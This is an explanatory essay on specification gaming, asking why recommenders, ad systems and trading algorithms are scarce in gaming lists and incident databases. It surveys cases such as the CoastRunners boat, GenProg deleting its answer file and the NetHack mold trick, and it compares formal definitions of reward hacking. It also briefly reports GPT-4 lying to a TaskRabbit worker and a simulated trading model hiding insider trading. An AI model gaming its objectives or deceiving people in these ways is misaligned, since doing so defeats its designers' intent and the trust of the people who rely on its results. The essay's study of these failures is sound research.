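# Why deployed production systems are scarce among documented cases of specification gaming

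## Specification gaming and the systems missing from the lists

Specification gaming is behavior that satisfies the literal objective given to a system without achieving what its designers intended. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student who gets a good grade by copying another's homework without learning the material. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, gaming that reward is usually called reward hacking. Some researchers use the two terms interchangeably, including Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*.

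The standard example of specification gaming comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course and players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The game doesn't directly reward getting around the course. OpenAI was training agents on it in 2016, and its researchers had put the game into an internal benchmark, assuming that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players without finishing the race.

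The learning algorithm worked as designed by raising the score, and the mistake was using the score as a proxy for performance in the race.

### Proxy and intended objectives

The score in CoastRunners was a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that a system is optimized for in place of what is wanted. The intended objective was to finish the race. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes three specifications. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy written into the system, and the revealed specification is the behavior people observe once the system runs in the real world. For the boat, these are winning the race, collecting points, and circling in a lagoon, though "revealed specification" fits loosely because the boat never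 left the game.

Nearly every machine learning system relies on a proxy, and many proxies are good enough. An image classifier, for example, learns to make few mistakes on a fixed set of labeled pictures, which stands in for classifying any picture correctly. Rudner and Toner count this among the tasks where a workable proxy is fairly easy to find. A proxy fails when improving the system's score on it makes the system worse at the intended objective. Definitions differ on how many of these failures count as gaming.

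Rudner and Toner's own real-world example is social media. Platforms measure engagement by quantities such as time on the site and the probability of a click. A system that maximizes engagement may learn to serve disinformation or extremist content to the people who find it engaging. Rudner and Toner reasonably hedge this claim with "it appears", since the brief illustrates the concept without measuring the effect.

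### What counts as deployed

A deployed production system is one in routine use on real users, customers or markets, so its outputs reach people outside the development team. The boat agent was not deployed in this sense, because it played a game in a research run at OpenAI and no one else had a stake in the result. A pre-release test doesn't count either, even when the model being tested is the one that will ship, because the testers are looking for faults and can throw the results away.

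Hobby projects are easier to mistake for production systems. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of a widely used list of cases, includes a Roomba whose owner connected it to a neural network and rewarded it for speed and for not hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it has no bumpers on the back. The Roomba was a commercial product and ran on a real floor, but the system that gamed the reward was its owner's experiment.

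Some cases are hard to classify as deployed or not. Amazon built a tool that rated job applicants' resumes by their similarity to those of past hires, and it learned to mark down language such as "women's" in "women's chess club captain". Rudner and Toner treat this as a real-world misspecification but note that nobody outside Amazon knows how far the company used the tool in practice. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms from AI, lists the timing of the boat race as "Post-deployment", although the race was in a video game. The phrase "in the wild" in OpenAI's title probably contributed to the confusion. A count of deployed cases based on the database's label would wrongly include the race.

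### How recommenders, ad systems and trading algorithms work

A recommender decides which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. X, formerly Twitter, is the convenient example because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023, while most platforms keep their designs confidential. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 version. Each time a user opened the For You feed, the system gathered roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A quick filter thinned these out. A neural network then predicted, for every post left, the probability $p_k$ that this user would react in each of several ways, and the system combined the predictions into one score:

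$$S = \sum_k w_k p_k$$

The weights $w_k$ included 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a retweet and 0.5 for a like. The posts with the highest scores went to the top.

Two invented posts show how the weights affect ranking. Suppose a holiday photo has a 20 percent chance of a like from this user, a 3 percent chance of a retweet and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply. On those three reactions it scores 0.10 + 0.03 + 0.0675, or just under 0.20. A quarrelsome political post has chances of 4, 1 and 2 percent, and scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30. The political post ranks higher, though the user is five times as likely to like the photo. In August 2026 X published new weights that cut the reply weight to 5.0. If the other two weights stay as they were, the photo now scores 0.155 and the political post 0.13, so the photo ranks higher. The neural network's forecasts are the same in both cases. The order changes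 because the platform gives replies less weight, and its choice of weights shapes the proxy.

The newer system keeps the weighted sum. The documentation that X (2026) released with its code lists 15 predicted actions, including clicking, watching a video, lingering on a post and following its author. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights. X calls the result a relevance score, so the intended objective is presumably relevance to the user. All 15 actions take place inside the app, and none of them measures whether the user was later glad to have spent the time there.

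Operators of large recommenders commonly retrain them on fresh logs, often daily or faster, though X's documentation doesn't give a schedule for its recommender. Platforms also tend to adjust the weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the logs record how people reacted to posts that the system itself picked. Each user sees only their own feed, while the company's staff see averages over all users.

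An advertising system picks which ad fills a slot, usually through an auction that runs as the page loads. A model predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate ad, or to buy something afterwards, and the system multiplies that probability by the advertiser's bid. An ad with a 1 percent chance of a click at $2 a click is worth 2 cents to the platform, so it loses to one with a 5 percent chance at 50 cents, which is worth 2.5 cents. Real auctions also adjust for ad quality, budgets and minimum prices. Campaigns start and stop all the time, so platforms update these models often, in some cases continuously. The user sees one ad, the advertiser sees a report of clicks, purchases and spending, and only the platform sees the whole auction. The advertiser wants sales that would not have happened otherwise, which a count of clicks or purchases does not measure directly.

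Trading algorithms vary more, and their owners publish little about them. One common kind forecasts price movements over anything from a fraction of a second to several days, and places orders to maximize expected profit after costs and within limits on risk. An execution algorithm has the narrower job of filling a large order at an average price close to some benchmark, such as the market's average trading price that day. Developers fit both kinds to historical data; some firms refit every night, while others leave a working model unchanged for months. Other traders can see the orders and prices, but the firm keeps the objective private. The proxy is unusually close to what the owner wants, since both are money. They can still differ when the profit figure leaves something out, such as a rare and very large loss or the legal rules against manipulating a market.

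### A/B tests

Companies that run recommenders and advertising systems decide whether a change is an improvement largely by A/B tests, randomized experiments that give two groups of live users different versions of a product and compare their metrics. Because users are assigned at random, if the metrics differ by more than chance would explain, the company can attribute the difference to the change. A version under test already determines what real people see, so it is much closer to deployment than to a laboratory run.

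The *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical example. X-Rec finds candidate items for recommendation on TikTok. Its developers launched it in two steps and tested each against what came before. The first version raised engagement with the category of content it was built for by 2.38 percent and had no significant effect on general engagement. The second added another 1.77 percent in the category and raised general engagement by 0.0111 percent. The developers report this last increase, about one part in 9,000, as statistically significant; with enough users, a platform can detect changes far too small for any user to notice.

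The test only shows changes in the metric it uses, though. If a company trains its recommender to raise engagement and then judges it by engagement, a win shows that the proxy went up, but not whether the intended objective improved. To find that out, the company has to measure something else, for instance by surveying users, or run a long-term holdout, in which it leaves a group of users on the old version for months so that slow effects have time to appear.

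### The puzzle

The boat agent and the For You feed each have a proxy that is easy to count, a strong optimizer working on it, and an intended objective that appears nowhere in the formula. The feed also runs every day, on a very large number of people. If optimizing an imperfect proxy produces gaming, then recommenders, ad systems and trading algorithms seem like obvious places to find it.

The best-known lists of specification gaming hardly mention deployed production systems. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, maintains the master list, and in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) she wrote that she meant it to be comprehensive. The first 52 entries in a 2024 copy, which run alphabetically from an aircraft-landing program to a soccer robot, include no recommender, advertising system or trading algorithm. The 26 anecdotes that Dharna and colleagues gathered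 in 2026 come from machine learning researchers and concern surprises that arose during research. Krakovna is a co-author there too, so the two are not independent surveys. Even the 2020 article by Krakovna and colleagues illustrates real-world gaming with a hypothetical traffic system that nudges people toward destinations that are easier to get to.

One of three proposed explanations for the gap is confidentiality. Companies may know of such failures and not disclose them, and outsiders can rarely check. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) cites a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. Companies may also keep systems secret for reasons other than embarrassment. When X widened its algorithm release in August 2026, it withheld the systems that use its Grok language model to predict rule-breaking posts. According to Business Standard's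 *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company said it did this to keep spammers and other bad actors from working around them.

Cases in deployed systems may also be scarce because they are harder to detect. A boat on fire in a lagoon is obvious to anyone who watches for a minute. But if a feed leaves people slightly worse informed over two years, there is no single moment when the problem is obvious, and even the company's own engineers may miss it. Rudner and Toner worry most about this sort of misspecification, which becomes apparent only over long timescales or at large scale.

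The remaining explanation is that the failures may be known, and even well documented, but classified under other names, such as misinformation, clickbait, discrimination or market abuse. Krakovna's list is for behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", and a feed that shows people somewhat too much outrage may not qualify.

A simpler explanation than these three is that gaming may be rarer in deployment. Companies test before they launch, give most systems narrow jobs, surround them with hand-written rules, and have a commercial reason to fix what goes wrong. If so, the lists include few deployed systems because there are few cases to list, whereas under the other explanations the shortage is weak evidence of how often gaming happens. More than one explanation could be true at once, and their relative importance could differ between a video feed and a trading desk.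 Rudner and Toner's brief has examples on both sides. Its main example of slow, pernicious misspecification is the social media recommender, but it also gives product recommendation as a typical narrow application, of the kind where specification problems "will often be detected quickly" and do limited damage if they are not.

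## What gaming lists and incident databases contain

The 2024 copy of Krakovna's master list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, and none is about a recommender, an advertising system or a trading algorithm. The table sorts the entries by setting and shows them next to the 26 anecdotes in the 2026 collection by Dharna and colleagues.

| Setting | Master list, 2024 copy | 2026 anecdotes |
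|---|---|---|
| Game | 24 | 11 |
| Simulator | 26 | 5 |
| Software, data or language-model task | 6 | 8 |
| Physical laboratory | 3 | 2 |
| Hobby device | 1 | 0 |
| Product released to the public (both video games) | 2 | 0 |
| Recommender, advertising system or trading algorithm | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 62 | 26 |

Sorting the cases takes some judgment. Agents that played hide-and-seek by surfing on boxes count under simulators because they exploited a physics engine, while an agent that played a neural network's imitation of the game Doom counts under games. A few entries don't make clear whether a robot was real, and these count as simulated. None of these choices affects the row for recommenders, ads and trading. Six cases, including the boat race, appear in both collections, which together contain 82 distinct cases.

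More than half of the games on the master list are old Atari or Nintendo titles. PlayFun, a program that teaches itself Nintendo games, pauses Tetris indefinitely to avoid losing. In simulations, creatures bred for speed grow very tall and fall over, which counts as moving fast. The physical cases include a circuit that was supposed to generate a steady oscillation but instead became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

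The software entries are closer to commercial work. GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and keeping the versions that do best on a test. One test compared a program's output with a text file of correct answers. GenProg deleted the file and had the program output nothing, so the two matched. Many companies would like to repair programs automatically, but GenProg was a research system, and the trick did no harm beyond wasting an experiment.

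### The borderline entries

The closest thing to a deployed production system on the master list is Elite Dangerous, an online space game. In 2016, the games site Kotaku reported that computer-controlled characters in the live game had begun attacking players with extremely powerful weapons. The explanation quoted in the entry is "some form of networking issue" that let the characters merge the statistics and abilities of different weapons. The entry mentions no score that the characters were maximizing and no process by which they learned, so it is unclear whether this malfunction was specification gaming.

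The other released product is a game that simulates evolution. In 2018 its programmer had to remove a survival strategy in which creatures gained energy by suffocating themselves. This fits the definition better, since selection for survival had favored creatures that exploited a flaw in how the game accounted for energy, but it still happened in a simulated world and only made the game less realistic. The Roomba entry, which describes an experiment by the robot's owner, is the only one in which a consumer device gamed an explicit reward in somebody's home.

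The list therefore has at most two deployed products. Under stricter criteria it has one, or none if a simulator sold as a game doesn't count.

### How a case gets onto the master list

Krakovna published the list in April 2018 with 30 entries, most of them merged from other people's collections. She also opened a public submission form, and according to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, publicity soon brought in a number of new submissions. The list later gained about 20 entries from the form. By April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the total at around 60.

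After that, growth seems to have nearly stopped. Only one of the 62 entries in the 2024 copy has an original source later than 2019. It describes a simulated cheetah that exploited an overflow error in 2021. The copy may have been out of date when it was stored, and the live spreadsheet may have gained entries since, particularly about language models. Still, the list's age doesn't explain why recommender systems are missing, because they were a large and much-discussed business well before 2019.

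According to the spreadsheet's credits, fourteen cases trace back to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* by Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), a collection of stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Ten are credited to the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, alone or with others, and seven came from three of Krakovna's AI safety colleagues who co-wrote the 2020 article with her. Together these sources account for half of the list. Krakovna merged other people's lists and credited them with finding the cases, and nobody searched through industries for examples. She estimated that she had spent only around ten hours on the list by the time it had 50 entries.

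Krakovna checked each suggestion against her rule that entries be clear hacks, and rejected behavior that was merely surprising. In practice, the rule is somewhat flexible.

Krakovna didn't apply the rule so strictly that only clear examples were included. One entry records that a simulated runner adopted odd gaits such as hopping and diving, which looks more like a poor way of running than a hack. Another reports no particular incident but describes a general weakness of planning agents, which tend to pick plans that run through the worst-modeled parts of their world. A third concerns a language model at OpenAI that wrote obscene text because a programming change had flipped the sign of its reward, so it was following its instructions by pursuing the opposite of the intended goal.

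The standard of evidence is also low, which is sensible for a list of illustrations. The original sources include a tweet, a GitHub bug report, several YouTube videos and a comment on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. Four entries are credited to "Anonymous form submission". An engineer at a video platform could have met this standard with a pseudonymous forum comment, if they knew of a trick that could be explained in two or three sentences.

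The list's purpose probably matters too. Krakovna used it to explain why safety problems need general solutions. People who hear of one case tend to reply that you can just close the loophole, which is harder to say after reading 50. She also thought the list caught on partly because it is fun to read about AI cheating in unexpected ways. A boat circling while on fire supports her argument and entertains readers better than a gradual decline in user satisfaction does.

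### Collections made by asking researchers

Lehman and colleagues instead asked researchers in digital evolution for stories. In that field, programs or simulated creatures compete on a numerical fitness score, and the winners leave slightly altered copies for the next round. The organizers sent a call to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions, and picked 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection. They grouped the stories under misspecified fitness functions, bugs that evolution exposed, results better than the experimenter had expected, and resemblances to biology. Only the first two groups are close to specification gaming.

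They explain why so few of these stories had reached print. When an experiment exploits a bug, the researcher generally sees a nuisance, fixes the bug and reruns the experiment. The surprise doesn't answer the experiment's question and has no obvious place in a scientific paper, so the stories spread by word of mouth, in research groups and as comic relief in talks.

Most of these people were academics, who had a professional interest in publishing and few trade secrets to protect. Even so, dozens of cases went unpublished until somebody asked for them. An engineer who fixes a similar fault in an advertising system has less reason to write it up, and nobody has sent advertising engineers a similar request.

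Dharna and colleagues sent the call for the sequel to their own networks and posted it on public social media. They also approached individual researchers who they thought might have a story, or who had told them one before, "e.g., over drinks at a conference". The call, printed in the paper's supplement, opens "Dear colleagues" and asks for occasions when AI surprised its creators, especially in ways that could be seen as unsafe.

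The call doesn't exclude deployed systems, since it covers AI of any type, mentions users as well as creators, and encourages people to forward it. But its instruction to anyone who "did not perform the experiment" is to suggest someone who could give a firsthand account, which assumes there was an experiment. It also offers contributors credit by name, which is attractive to academics but awkward for employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. The accompanying sample anecdote was a guide to length, detail and "surprise factor", and a ranking system that slowly makes its users less satisfied has little of the last.

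Dharna and colleagues narrow the scope further by mostly leaving out staged tests of whether a model will misbehave and concentrating on surprises that arose "while pursuing research objectives". They wanted to exclude demonstrations such as one in which a language model, acting as a stock trader in a simulated company, engaged in insider trading and tried to cover it up. But read literally, the wording also excludes live recommenders, which pursue business objectives. The anecdotes mention engagement once, in a hypothetical. After describing a language model that was rewarded for positive sentiment and steered every story toward a wedding party, Dharna and colleagues imagine a content moderation model that collapses in the same way under a narrow proxy for engagement.

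Of the 26 anecdotes, 10 come from the public record and 16 count as new, though that label is sometimes loose. The new cases include CycleGAN, an image-translation system that hid a copy of an aerial photograph in the fine noise of the map it was drawing. Researchers published that finding in 2017, and it was already on Krakovna's list. Not all 26 anecdotes describe gaming. Four are mainly about strong or inventive play, including AlphaGo's Move 37, and one is about a physics program that found a quantum experiment its author had thought impossible.

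Three of the anecdotes come closer to the outside world than the rest:

- A learned controller at the Swiss Plasma Center kept the plasma stable in a real fusion reactor, but did so with magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists asked the team not to use that strategy again, and the team took the coils away from the controller and retrained it.
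- GPT-4, in a safety test before its release, told a real worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit that it had a vision impairment, so that he or she would solve a visual puzzle for it. A researcher had suggested hiring someone and was relaying the messages.
- Claude 3 Opus, in an internal test at Anthropic, remarked that an out-of-place sentence about pizza toppings might be there to test it.

The reactor case is the most serious of the three, because a costly machine could have broken. Experts were watching closely, knew what each coil was for and could stop the experiment. None of the three systems was in routine use at the time.

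### What incident databases admit

Incident databases focus on harm, so deployed systems are much easier to find in them. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and its editors admit an event if published reports allege that an AI system harmed people, property or the environment, or nearly did. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to identify events in news articles. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is the broadest of the three because it also includes public disputes in which nobody may have been harmed.

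The first 40 entries of the AI Incident Database include at least four possible proxy failures outside the laboratory. One is Amazon's resume tool, although it is unclear how far the company used it. Another, the database's first entry, is YouTube Kids, which showed children disturbing videos. Some uploaders disguised their videos to get past the filters, so it is hard to tell from outside how much of the blame belongs to the ranking objective and how much to the people exploiting it.

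The navigation app Waze is a clearer case. During the 2017 wildfires around Los Angeles, navigation apps sent drivers toward streets near the flames because those streets had so little traffic. Travel time is normally a good proxy for what a driver wants, but here it left out the danger from the fire. News outlets had already reported on this real traffic system with a bad proxy when Krakovna and colleagues wrote about their hypothetical one.

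The database also has an entry for the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, a large investor had set an execution algorithm to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts at 9 percent of the trading volume over the previous minute, without regard to price or time. The algorithm used volume as a proxy for the market's capacity to absorb the sale. As prices fell, other traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth, so volume rose even though there were fewer real buyers, and the algorithm sold faster. Economists still dispute how much of the crash this order caused.

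These cases don't give a reliable total, mainly because the databases record harms better than causes. The OECD monitor and AIAAIC classify events largely by the kind of harm, the people affected and the industry. The AI Incident Database does have schemes for classifying causes. An early one, from the Georgetown center that published Rudner and Toner's brief, classifies failures as failures of specification, robustness or assurance. In a specification failure, the system's behavior didn't match what its designers or operators really intended. A later scheme, called Goals, Methods and Failures, lists many technical causes, including a misaligned objective, and separates known causes from potential ones.

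Annotators usually work from press reports, and a journalist writing about a harmful feed seldom knows what the feed was optimizing, so an annotator who wants to attribute the harm to the objective often has to guess. A search by cause will therefore miss proxy failures whose objective was never made public, while a search by harm returns cases of discrimination, misinformation and financial loss whatever their cause. Errors can also inflate the count of deployed cases, as when the boat race was filed as a post-deployment event.

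### Visible tricks and visible harms

One possible explanation for what both kinds of collection contain is that a gaming list needs a visible trick, an incident database needs a visible harm, and a slow proxy failure has neither. The research anecdotes give this some support. When Jakob Foerster and his colleagues trained agents to fight battles in StarCraft II, they saw the rewards going up and assumed that the training was working. They discovered the problem only when they watched the agents, which were running out of the area where they had control so that the game's own, fairly competent AI took over and fought for them.

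An agent in the dungeon game NetHack at first appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40 percent of its attempts, where earlier methods had often failed. Its developers then found that it was staying on the first level and eating a hallucinogenic yellow mold, which made every monster on the screen change shape at random until one looked like the Oracle. The program that checked for success counted the lookalike as the Oracle.

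In both cases, the metric alone suggested success, and the researchers discovered the gaming by watching a few runs. That method doesn't work as well for a recommender, because every item in a given feed may be a defensible choice. Dharna and colleagues warn that misaligned behavior may be both harder to detect and more harmful once a system is deployed.

Nearly all the entries in the master list have a mechanism that somebody worked out and can explain briefly, covering what the system did and why that raised its score. The behavior is not always visible, however. Only 28 of the 62 entries include a video or picture. CycleGAN's hidden photograph was invisible to the naked eye. In another entry, neural networks seemed to have learned to tell edible from poisonous mushrooms but had really picked up on the alternating order in which the examples arrived.

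An incident database can include harm that its victims couldn't see. A woman whose resume got a low rating from Amazon's tool would have had no way of knowing, and the case is in the database because journalists reported it. But an entry needs a date, a system and somebody who was harmed, and these are hard to identify for a slow failure unless a researcher or a leaked document supplies them.

The explanation fits slow failures fairly well, but it fits Waze and the flash crash poorly, because their harm was sudden and the fault in the proxy is easy to explain. The flash crash happened eight years before Krakovna published her list, and the fires had been in the news a few months before. Perhaps nobody in her circle thought to submit these cases. Or perhaps they did not look like gaming, because Waze was doing what a routing program is meant to do when it sent drivers down empty streets, and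 the selling algorithm followed a fixed rule without discovering anything.

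## Whether engagement, advertising and trading failures count as gaming

Waze and the selling algorithm in the flash crash both followed their instructions without producing what their users wanted. Whether that is specification gaming depends on the definition. Researchers use several definitions, which differ in how they classify the kind of failure that a feed or a trading program is likely to have.

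### The definitions

Krakovna's test compares the literal wording of an objective with what its designers intended. It works well for anecdotes because it requires no measurements. But it doesn't specify how far short of the intended outcome a system must fall, or who decides what is clearly a hack.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They work with policies, where a policy is a complete rule for what a system does in each situation, and they write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average. Two reward functions, such as a proxy $R_1$ and a true reward $R_2$, are hackable if the available policies include some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

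$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In words, switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. A switch that leaves either unchanged doesn't count. Their example is a robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen cleaned and cares equally about all three. If the proxy rewards only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, so the proxy is hackable. If it rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no switch can raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

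This definition applies to objectives rather than incidents, so a proxy is hackable if a harmful improvement exists among the available policies, even if no system ever finds it. Skalse and colleagues chose this strict standard because nobody can predict which policies a learning algorithm will pass through on its way to a high score. They proved that hardly any proxy is unhackable. If the available policies include every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that chooses actions partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is constant.

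Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that would pick out actual cases. They saw two problems with the informal idea that hacking means optimizing a proxy until the true reward falls. Optimizing the exact opposite of the true reward would make the true reward fall, but the opposite was never a reasonable proxy. They also wouldn't necessarily call it hacking when optimization produces mediocre results that aren't obviously bad, so a definition needs a threshold.

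They solve both problems with a reference point that they call the base policy. The proxy has to correlate positively with the true reward $R$ across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does:

$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R).$$

In one simulation, a few autonomous cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The proxy is average speed and the true objective is a short total commute. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that cars on the highway moved freely while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Measured by commute time, the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving.

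If specification gaming requires a proxy that is positively correlated with the intended goal, OpenAI's obscene language model would not belong on Krakovna's list, because the sign of its reward was flipped.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, classify mechanisms instead of setting a threshold. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their version, optimization causes the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimizer's goal to collapse, which can happen in four ways:

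- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. Suppose satisfaction and the noise in clicks are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally. A post that is 2 units above average on clicks will then, on average, be only 1 unit above average on satisfaction.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Waze's preference for empty streets during the wildfires fits fairly well here.
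- Causal: acting on the proxy changes how it relates to the goal. Someone who uses a model of wind speeds to site windmills may build so many that they slow the wind. The flash-crash algorithm is similar, to the extent that its own sales raised the volume it was following.
- Adversarial: somebody else, with different goals, causes the collapse.

Manheim and Garrabrant say the regressional form can't be avoided, because every inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top of the range. Including it makes the category very wide. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about, and that any natural definition including it is "really broad".

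### Three rankings of the same posts

Suppose a platform wants satisfied users but ranks posts by predicted clicks. Its current ranking, A, gets 10 clicks per visit and an average satisfaction of 7 out of 10. Ranking B gets 12 clicks and a satisfaction of 5. Ranking C gets 12 clicks and a satisfaction of 7.1, but another ranking, D, would get a satisfaction of 9.

| Definition | Ranking B | Ranking C |
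|---|---|---|
| Krakovna's test | Gaming if the way it wins clicks is clearly a hack | Merely suboptimal |
| Skalse and colleagues | Shows that clicks are hackable | Not against A; against D, it depends on D's clicks |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, with A as the base policy | Hacking, if clicks and satisfaction correlate under A | Not hacking |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | A Goodhart effect, of a form the numbers don't reveal | Possibly a regressional effect |

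B is fairly easy to classify, apart from the question of what counts as a hack. C is harder because it beats A on both measures and ties with B on clicks, so neither comparison makes the proxy hackable. But if D gets 11 clicks, switching from D to C raises clicks and lowers satisfaction from 9 to 7.1, which meets the definition. If D gets 13, the optimizer failed to find a ranking that was better on both measures.

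Clicks are still hackable if C and D tie. Without B, and with C and D both at 12 clicks, no switch among A, C and D raises clicks while lowering satisfaction. But the platform could also serve D on half of all visits and A on the rest, for an average of 11 clicks and a satisfaction of 8. Switching from that mixture to C raises clicks to 12 and lowers satisfaction to 7.1. The theorem about stochastic policies generalizes this result well beyond this example. Nearly every real proxy is therefore hackable under this definition, so the definition can't be used to count cases.

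The definition in *Correlated Proxies* separates B from C, but what it counts as hacking depends on the base policy. B wouldn't count if the base were a purely chronological feed with a satisfaction of 4, and C would count if the base were a ranking that scored 8. In an A/B test, the obvious base policy is the version the control group sees, but that version changes with every release. If the platform adopts B and its next release raises satisfaction to 5.2, that release isn't hacking relative to B, even though users were better off under A.

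Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a result that gives some support to the view that gaming is rarer in deployment. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and let $\chi^2$ measure how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions that occur. With gains in standard deviations,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

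With a correlation of 0.6 and a proxy gain of 0.1, a $\chi^2$ of 0.01 makes the square-root term 0.08, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.03. If $\chi^2$ is 0.04, the term is 0.16 and the guarantee disappears. A small change to a live product is therefore safer than training from scratch on the same proxy. But companies ship many small changes, and a hundred of them can add up to a large one. The guarantee for each change also assumes that the proxy still correlates with the true reward under the previous version.

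For large departures, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimizing the metric is useless for the true goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. C's tiny gain resembles the weak law, and B resembles the strong one. The paper proves that which law holds depends on how the gap between metric and goal is distributed, and that long tails, where enormous gaps are not especially rare, favor harm. On a feed, a long tail could be a few posts that attract huge numbers of clicks but annoy nearly everyone.

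### Whose intention counts, and who did the exploiting

The example relied on the assumption that the platform wanted satisfied users. In real cases the true objective is rarely stated, and definitions of hacking differ on whose objective counts. Laidlaw and colleagues take the true reward to be the one underlying the system designer's intent, while Manheim and Garrabrant refer to the goal of whoever is optimizing. Skalse and colleagues write about aligning systems with users' intentions, though their formula works for any pair of objectives.

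Clickbait is the mildest difficulty. A ranker trained on clicks promotes headlines that promise more than their articles deliver, although the platform wanted articles that readers would value. Much like the boat in CoastRunners, the ranker meets its literal objective but not the intended one. However, the publisher also contributed by writing the headline. If publishers were already writing such headlines before anyone ranked by clicks, the ranker exploited a flaw in its proxy, in the limited sense that training pushed it toward that flaw. If they started because the ranker promoted such headlines, the failure is at least partly adversarial.

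If the feed leaves its users worse off but earns exactly the revenue its owner wanted, it has done what the owner intended. An economist might call the users' loss an externality, a harm that falls on people other than those who made the decision, and the usual remedies are taxes, liability or regulation. But if the true reward is the users' interests, the same feed may be hacking. The mathematics doesn't determine which view is right, because $R$ is whatever objective someone puts into the formula.

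Companies' public statements can make this harder. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) quotes a 2012 blog post about YouTube in which Google said that more viewing "signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". By this account, Google wanted happy viewers and used watch time as a proxy. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, says this had the side effect of encouraging conspiracy theories, since people who believe that the rest of the media is lying keep watching YouTube. If he is right, that looks like gaming against the stated goal. But if the real goal was advertising revenue, the system was achieving its goal, and encouraging conspiracy theories was a side effect.

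Krakovna's test requires knowing what the designers intended. Outsiders can't easily tell which goal a company had, and its engineers, managers and shareholders may not have agreed on one. For a commercial recommender, the relevant discussions are usually private, so the explanation based on definitions overlaps with the one based on confidentiality.

In advertising, the advertiser and the platform can intend different things. If an advertiser pays according to how many people bought something after seeing its ad, a system can raise that count by showing the ad to people who were already about to buy. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the ad view and the purchase have a shared cause, the customer's existing interest, so showing more ads this way raises the count without adding sales. The advertiser has reason to call this gaming, but the platform earns its fee either way, so the system works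 relative to the platform's own revenue goal.

#### Publishers who write for the ranker

The computer scientist Robin Hill, in *Gaming the System*, defines gaming as "discovery and exploitation, by an agent" of a system's unintended affordances to get around its intended benefit. In her model, the designers' rules accept a set of objects $M$, the designers want some vaguer set $G$, and a transgressor constructs an object $X$ that is in $M$ but not in $G$. A publisher who reshapes posts until the ranker favors them, without improving them, fits this model exactly, but the publisher is the agent and the AI system is what is being gamed.

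Manheim and Garrabrant would treat this as adversarial and distinguish two kinds. If publishers study a known metric and adapt to it for their own purposes, the case falls under Campbell's law, an older observation that people corrupt whatever indicator others use to make decisions. If the platform pays publishers according to the metric, it is a cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

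Thomas and Uminsky cite research by Chaslot, who collected 84,695 YouTube videos in one week of April 2019 and counted the channels from which YouTube recommended each one. A video from the Russian state outlet RT was an extreme outlier, although it had only about 55,000 views. Chaslot inferred that Russians had become good at manipulating the algorithm. The counts show that YouTube recommended RT unusually widely, but not whether or how RT deliberately caused this.

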